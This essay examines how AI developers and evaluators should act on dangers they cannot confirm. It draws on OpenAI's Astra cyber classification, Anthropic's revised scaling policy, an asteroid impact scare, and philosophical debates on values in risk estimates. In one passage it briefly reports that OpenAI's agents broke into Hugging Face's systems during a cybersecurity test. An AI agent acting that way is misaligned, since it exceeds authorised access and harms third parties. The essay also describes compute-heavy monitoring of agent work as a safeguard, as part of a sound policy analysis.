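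As a precaution, OpenAI delayed full access for developers who wanted to build the model into their own software, and restricted advanced security work to vetted professionals. It also offered $10 million in credits to people working on cyber defence. In *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, Goldman (2026) quoted both the company's admission that it lacked definitive evidence and a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that this was the first model that "hits" High. Her own summary followed Altman and said OpenAI believed the model had crossed the threshold.

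### Astra

OpenAI classes a model as "Critical" in cybersecurity, its highest level, if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out this level for Astra, an unreleased model, but gave no probability.

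Acting on an unconfirmed danger required more of OpenAI this time, because its *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards for a High model before release, but for a Critical model during development as well. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. The word "potential" in the headline of Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reflects the uncertainty about those capabilities.

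On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) replaced "cannot rule out" with "we now believe". Astra had scored perfectly on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. Since the model might have seen some of that material in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on it than the previous model and used two flaws nobody had known about. When experts had it attack a hardened browser and operating system, it also found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks.

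The burden of the August precaution is hard to isolate because OpenAI was also responding to a confirmed danger. Its agents had recently broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" to research, including monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors and a two-week pause in some training. OpenAI links the pause to the Hugging Face incident, whereas the extra monitoring of Astra followed directly from the August statement.

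Safeguards can also get in the way of legitimate users. OpenAI warned that Astra's would sometimes slow or stop their work, including work unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported this warning, but also called Astra a "critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had applied the label "critical" to the model's capability, and claimed that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to allow release. Similarly, a deadly virus can pose a low risk in a laboratory with good containment.

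The September finding doesn't settle whether the August precaution was wise, because that depends on how likely the danger looked on 7 August, which OpenAI did not say.

### How much caution can "cannot rule out" support?

Suppose a set of safeguards costs $20 million and would halve the chance of a cyberattack that does $10 billion of damage. The safeguards are worth their cost if the chance of the attack without them is above 0.4%. Someone who can't rule out the attack will often think it at least that likely, so being unable to rule it out is a fair reason to act. If the safeguards cost $2 billion, the threshold is 40%, and being unable to rule out the attack is far from enough to justify them.

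The company that makes this calculation also pays for the safeguards. If the same attack would cost society $10 billion but the company only $1 billion, the company's threshold for the $20 million safeguards is 4%, ten times society's. A company that honestly estimated the chance at 2% would have a financial reason to skip a precaution that society should want.

At both companies, insiders have the main say. A group of OpenAI leaders oversees its framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Outsiders may also be unable to check whether the safeguards are in place. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critic's review of the July 2025 release, argues that OpenAI's standard for securing High models is too vague for any outsider to disprove a claim to have met it.

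Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that false alarms erode a company's credibility and lead to calls for looser standards, while missed dangers let harm build up unseen. The paper offers no data on AI companies to support this, but after official reviews called for fewer false alarms, American tornado forecasters did start requiring stronger evidence before issuing a warning.

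### Anthropic changes its policy

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every leading developer should do.

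| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | What it recommends for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams to make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extend ASL-3-level protections to more uses and advise governments | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with much tighter security |
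| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Ambitious security research, full logs of AI development and outside review | The same argument even for groups backed by powerful states and for malicious employees |

Anthropic says it can't promise to follow the right-hand column if its competitors don't. It would still delay a model able to fit two years of recent AI progress into one if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, but only while it believed it had a significant lead. It would also delay such a model to match its competitors' safety if every competitor near that level of capability could show that it had contained the risk.

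Anthropic gave three reasons for changing how much caution it would promise. Tests had left it unsure whether models had crossed its thresholds, which weakened its case to governments and rivals. The political climate had turned against regulation. And a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards for more advanced models. None of these reasons implies that the danger had shrunk, and Anthropic did not claim to have changed its estimate of the risk.

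Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* quotes Kaplan telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". His argument is about how much risk a pause would remove. If the danger comes from whichever company first builds a very powerful model, and several are close behind the leader, a pause by one may remove almost none of the risk. Anthropic thinks such a pause could even make things worse, because the least careful developers would set the pace.

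But every developer can say the same, and if they all do, none will pause. The old policy was partly meant to prevent this by setting an example, and Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. So one company's promise can influence the others, though adopting a similar policy is much easier than pausing. Anthropic kept its promise while the safeguards were affordable and withdrew it when it expected them to become very expensive, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it had found a better argument or just a convenient one. Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026.

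The new policy does require the company to be more open about its beliefs. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, and acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its contribution looks small next to that of rival models. If that comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board must approve the report. A reader could therefore learn that Anthropic is releasing a model it considers dangerous, a step the old policy was supposed to prevent.

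### Asteroid 2024 YR4

In early 2025, astronomers faced a danger they could not confirm, and they responded by publishing numerical estimates of the risk. A telescope in Chile had discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in late December 2024. It was probably 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city, and had a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032.

The International Asteroid Warning Network, which links observatories and space agencies, had agreed long before to issue a warning whenever an asteroid more than 10 metres wide has at least a 1% chance of impact. The chance passed 1% in late January, and the network issued its warning within days. A second international group, which plans space missions against asteroids and has its own 1% threshold for larger objects, took up the case in early February. Preparations on the ground, such as planning evacuations, are recommended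 once the chance of impact reaches 10%.

NASA's estimate reached 3.1% on 18 February, the highest it had ever given for an asteroid of that size or larger. It fell to 0.28% two days later and to 0.004% by 24 February.

The chance can rise and fall like this without anyone making a mistake. Astronomers work out the region of space where the asteroid could be on the critical date. In a simplified example, the region is a strip 1.27 million kilometres long, and the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere on it. The Earth, about 12,700 kilometres wide, covers 1% of the strip. New observations cut the strip to 410,000 kilometres with the Earth still inside, and the chance rises to 3.1%. Further observations usually shorten the strip until the Earth lies outside it, and the chance drops to almost nothing. If 3.1% is well calibrated, about 97 of every 100 such alarms will end this way, so the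 warning was worth issuing only because a notification and a few meetings take little effort.

No single institution had to decide how alarmed to be once the asteroid had been spotted. NASA and the European Space Agency calculated the odds of an impact separately, and the astronomers had no product whose release depended on the answer. They could calculate the odds because the laws of motion are well tested and the possible impact had a date. Publishing the odds doesn't change an asteroid's path, but announcing a danger in an AI model may change how the company trains the model and how attackers try to use it.

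The time it takes to resolve the uncertainty also matters. Telescopes settled whether the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth within about two months of its discovery. Anthropic says its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the test results aren't strong evidence that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

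### Publishing a number for AI

Anthropic and OpenAI publish thresholds that describe what a model can do, but not how probable it must be that a model has reached a threshold before safeguards are required. California's 2025 law on advanced AI has the same gap. It defines catastrophic risk with specific amounts of harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident, but its only requirement for likelihood is that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Aviation regulators, by contrast, expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate such rates by testing parts and counting failures, but nobody can yet do the same for the chance that a model will contribute to an attack.

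Developers could at least forecast the results of their own tests. On 7 August, OpenAI could have published the probability that its further testing would put Astra at the Critical level, a question that was answered 25 days later. If developers did this for every model they couldn't clear, readers could grade the forecasts with a proper scoring rule and learn whether "cannot rule out" usually means 5% or 60%. Each developer could also state in advance the probability at which each safeguard applies, as the asteroid network does. Outside evaluators would have to decide whether a model had reached the level, since a company that judged its own models could make its forecasts come true. The forecasts would cover only what a model can do, not whether anyone will use it to cause a catastrophe.

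## Can estimates of risk be kept free of values at all?

If evaluators published the probability that an AI model is dangerous, governments and customers could each compare it with their own thresholds. This assumes that evaluators can estimate the probability without first deciding how bad a mistake would be. Some philosophers of science think this is impossible, and the dispute goes back to a 1950s exchange between Richard Rudner and Richard Jeffrey.

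### A borderline result

Suppose an evaluator has to judge whether a new model can break into computer networks without human help. Based on earlier models, she expects a model with this capability to succeed in half of her simulated break-ins, and one without it to succeed in a fifth. Before testing, she thinks there is a 20% chance the new model has the capability.

The model succeeds in 7 of 20 attempts and fails in 12. In the remaining attempt it reaches its target only after the simulated network has crashed and restarted, so she can't tell whether the model broke in or the crash let it in. If she leaves that attempt out, the odds that the model has the capability increase by a factor of about 2.2, and her credence rises from 20% to 35%. If she counted it as a failure, her credence would be 25%, and if she counted it as a success, 58%.

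### Rudner and Jeffrey

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. No hypothesis is ever certain, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. We need to be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wrote that it would be interesting to know what probability the bomb physicists had demanded before the first test, and whether they had thought about the problem in this form. This was six years before Pearl Buck published Compton's limit of three in a million.

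By this argument, the evaluator can't call the model dangerous or safe on the evidence alone. If clearing a dangerous model would do nine times as much harm as flagging a harmless one, she should flag any model she thinks is more than 10% likely to be dangerous, including this one. If the two mistakes would be equally harmful, she should flag only models she thinks are more than 50% likely to be dangerous, so she should clear this one.

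Jeffrey (1956) reversed the argument in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. He reasoned that if accepting a hypothesis requires judging the harm from a mistake, scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, because they can't know how others will use them. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. The evidence that the batch is safe might be strong enough for a vet vaccinating a pet monkey but too weak for a doctor vaccinating a child. The doctor's standard would be too strict for the vet, so the laboratory should give both of them the same probability and let each decide.

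Similarly, a school that wants to run the new model on a computer with no network connection might accept a 35% chance that the model can break into networks, while a power company would not. The evaluator can give both the 35% estimate, but no single verdict of "dangerous" or "safe" suits both.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that determining the probability to be 35% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 35%, and accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including ones about probabilities. He admitted that his view faced serious difficulties. For example, it needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and physics textbooks state laws without attaching probabilities to them. He wrote that these difficulties "may be fatal" to his view but could not be used to defend Rudner's.

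Jeffrey's answer works for the evaluator's beliefs. She can be 35% confident without having concluded that 35% is exactly right, just as she can lean towards a candidate without having decided how to vote. Hatchwell's *Individual values and inductive risk* defends Jeffrey along related lines, using theories of how to model rational belief.

Publishing an estimate is an action, and the stakes rightly affect when the evaluator decides it is good enough to publish. If a mistake would be disastrous, she should run another hundred attempts first. This doesn't bias the estimate, because if 35% is her honest credence, she can't expect the new attempts to raise it on average. Adding ten points "to be safe" does bias it, and a user whose threshold already reflects the stakes would then count them twice.

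### Choices inside the test

The evaluator also makes choices before she has a number to publish. The philosopher Carl Hempel used the term "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that scientists run this risk when they choose a method, classify data and interpret results, as well as when they reach a conclusion.

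Her examples come from studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Some undosed animals also get cancer, so researchers must decide how big a difference between the dosed and undosed groups to treat as real. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. The evaluator faces the same trade-off if she flags a model when its success rate passes a threshold.

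| Successes needed in 20 attempts | Harmless models flagged | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9% | 6% |
| 8 | 3% | 13% |
| 9 | 1% | 25% |

Researchers often require a result that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, which here means at least 8 successes. By that convention, the evaluator would miss dangerous models about four times as often as she flagged harmless ones. She needs a better test to reduce both errors. With 40 attempts and a cut-off of 14 successes, both error rates would be about 2%.

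Douglas argues that values should help scientists decide which errors to risk when the evidence leaves a choice open, but that they can't make a hypothesis true or count as evidence for it. She thinks Jeffrey's division of labour fails because the officials who use a study never see most of these choices and so can't weigh their consequences. Scientists also have authority, so others act on what they say, and scientists are as responsible as anyone else for the foreseeable results of their mistakes.

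Douglas's argument is about how the evaluator ought to choose when the evidence leaves a choice open. The evaluator could avoid relying on values by tossing a coin to decide how to count the odd attempt, but that would be irresponsible when the safety of a power grid is at stake.

The evaluator can avoid this particular choice by publishing the 7 successes, the 12 failures and a description of the crash. Interpreting the results is harder. Her simulated network may lack the defences of a real one, which would make the model look more dangerous than it is, and she may have given the model poor instructions, which would make it look less dangerous. Repeating the test would not show which error is larger.

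### Choices nobody can trace

Evaluators can correct for a bias they know about. A doctor who knows that a medical test gives too many false positives can allow for that when she estimates the probability of disease. Likewise, the choice of a strict or lenient test need not distort the final probability if the person estimating it knows the test's error rates.

The philosopher Eric Winsberg argues that climate scientists can't keep their estimates of risk free of values. They estimate the probability of future warming partly from computer models that many people have built over decades. At each stage, someone decided which process to represent next and how to simplify it, often because some predictions mattered more to society than others. Nobody can now work out how each decision affected the result, so nobody can correct for them all.

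Parker, in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, thinks this exaggerates the influence of values. Scientists may add a process to a model because they already have the computer code for it, or because a leading group has added it. She also points out that a defender of Jeffrey can accept that values help determine which evidence people collect, since Jeffrey objects only if values affect how people judge what that evidence supports.

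AI evaluators may face a milder version of Winsberg's problem. A set of test tasks may come from several teams, who chose some tasks because they feared a particular attack and others because a computer could grade them. The evaluator may not know which reason applied to which task. Choosing tasks for convenience can bias a result as much as a value judgment about harm can, so showing that values had little influence would not show that the estimate was accurate.

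### One box for the result

Official reports often require evaluators to put their conclusions in fixed categories. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (Steele, 2012) revives Rudner's conclusion by examining the form in which advisers must communicate and the difference between private and public decisions. An adviser may privately hold a complicated opinion, but she has to translate it into whatever form the policy process uses, and the translation can introduce errors that matter.

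Suppose the official form has three boxes for the chance that a model is dangerous: low (below 10%), moderate (10% to 50%) and high (above 50%). If the evaluator's credence is exactly 35%, she can tick "moderate" without making any value judgment. But if she can only say that the chance is between 25% and 58%, the evidence doesn't determine whether she should tick "moderate" or "high", and she might reasonably choose by considering which mistake would be worse.

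A form that allows only "flagged" or "not flagged" is worse. Suppose the rule is to flag a model after 8 successes, and an official who knows the test's error rates also starts with a 20% credence. If he hears only the result, he should lower his credence to about 3% for "not flagged" and raise it to about 87% for "flagged". Which result he hears depends on how the evaluator counted the attempt with the crash, although her own credence is 35%.

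When a form requires evaluators to choose between fixed categories, its designers can decide in advance how to treat borderline results. Anthropic's 2025 rule for models it couldn't clear is an example. Such a rule still contains a value judgment, but anyone can read and object to it, and evaluators don't have to make a new judgment for each model.

### Hedged reports

Gregor Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) argues that advisers need not choose between plain answers such as "dangerous" and "safe". They can report a range, show how the result changes with each doubtful assumption, or make the conclusion conditional on the assumption. Betz objects on democratic grounds to experts building their own values into their findings, because this lets a few unelected people help set society's goals.

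His model is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its authors. It distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a process that scientists hardly understand to a quantity for which they can give a full set of probabilities. Authors should claim only as much as their state of knowledge allows. By this standard, few people could defend a precise p(doom), though people might be able to defend the claim that current evidence doesn't rule out a catastrophe.

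Douglas had already replied that even a statement of uncertainty could be wrong, and that deciding whether it is accurate enough to publish is a moral judgment. Betz answers that a scientist can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as "plutonium is toxic". He grants that such claims could in theory be mistaken, but argues that policymakers don't need to worry about that.

However, a claim weak enough to be secure may not help anyone decide. Suppose the evaluator also admits that her starting credence of 20% was a guess and that anything from 5% to 50% would be reasonable. The chance that the model has the capability is then between about 7% and 84%. Almost any user who is unsure what to do will have a threshold inside that range. To narrow it, the evaluator has to decide which assumptions to leave out, and she again faces Rudner's question of how sure she needs to be.

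The evaluator can do better by reporting what the test showed separately from what she believed beforehand. The results multiply the odds of danger by between 1.4 and 5.4, depending on how one counts the unusual attempt. A reader who initially puts the probability of danger at 5% ends up between 7% and 22%, and one who starts at 50% ends up between 58% and 84%. Each can then apply a threshold. These figures still depend on the assumption that dangerous models succeed half the time and harmless ones a fifth of the time, but the evaluator can state that assumption, and readers can change it.

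### Do the stakes affect what we know?

Some philosophers go further and defend pragmatic encroachment, the view that whether someone knows something depends partly on what she stands to lose if she is wrong.

Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath give the example of a traveller in Boston who asks whether a train stops at the smaller stations on its way to Providence. A stranger says that it does. If the traveller is merely curious, he seems to know this. But if his career depends on getting off at one of those stations, he seems not to know it until he has checked, though he has heard the same thing. In *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005), Jason Stanley defends a similar view with the example of someone who remembers that a bank opens on Saturdays, and who may or may not have an urgent bill to pay.

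Fantl and McGrath think the stakes can affect whether someone knows something without affecting her credence. The curious traveller and the anxious one can both be 95% confident that the train will stop, but that might be enough for only the curious one to know it. Brian Weatherson similarly thinks the stakes can affect whether someone believes something outright, meaning that she treats it as settled, without changing her credence. If either view is right, an evaluator who is 97% sure that a model is harmless might know that it is safe for a school but not that it is safe for a power company, though she should still report 97% to both.

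On a few versions of this view, the stakes do affect probabilities. Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence consists of what she knows. If he is right and knowledge depends on the stakes, higher stakes can take away some of her evidence and so change the probabilities it supports. Roger Clarke argues that to believe something is to have a credence of 1 in it, relative to the possibilities one is taking seriously. Higher stakes can make someone take more possibilities seriously, and her credence may then fall below 1. Sarah Moss argues that people can have knowledge about probabilities as well as about plain facts, and that the stakes can affect this knowledge too. That would give Rudner's reply to Jeffrey a modern form, since the evaluator might know that the chance is 35% when little depends on it, but not when a great deal does.

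None of these views justifies raising p(doom) on the grounds that extinction would be terrible. On these views, high stakes can only make someone less certain or cause her to lose knowledge she had. If a needless ban would be very harmful, the stakes can also make her less certain that AI is dangerous.

### What disclosure can achieve

Betz notes that Douglas herself recommends making findings conditional on the value judgments behind them, which is close to his own advice. Rudner also wanted scientists to disclose their value judgments. He thought they would be more objective if they were precise about which ones they were making and which others they could have made.

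For the borderline model, an evaluator who followed this advice would publish the counts, a description of the odd attempt, her starting credence, the error rates for each cut-off and the rule for choosing a box. If she chose a cut-off of 7 successes because she thought missing a dangerous model was worse than flagging a safe one, she would say so, and a user who disagreed could apply a cut-off of 9 to the same results.

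However, she can disclose only the choices she has noticed. A second team that built its own test without seeing hers might reveal some that she missed, because a large difference between their results would show that something in the design mattered. The comparison might not reveal an assumption that both teams shared.

Disclosure is also harder for a personal estimate such as p(doom), which isn't based on counts or cut-offs. If the severity effect has raised a forecaster's estimate without her noticing, she can't disclose its influence.
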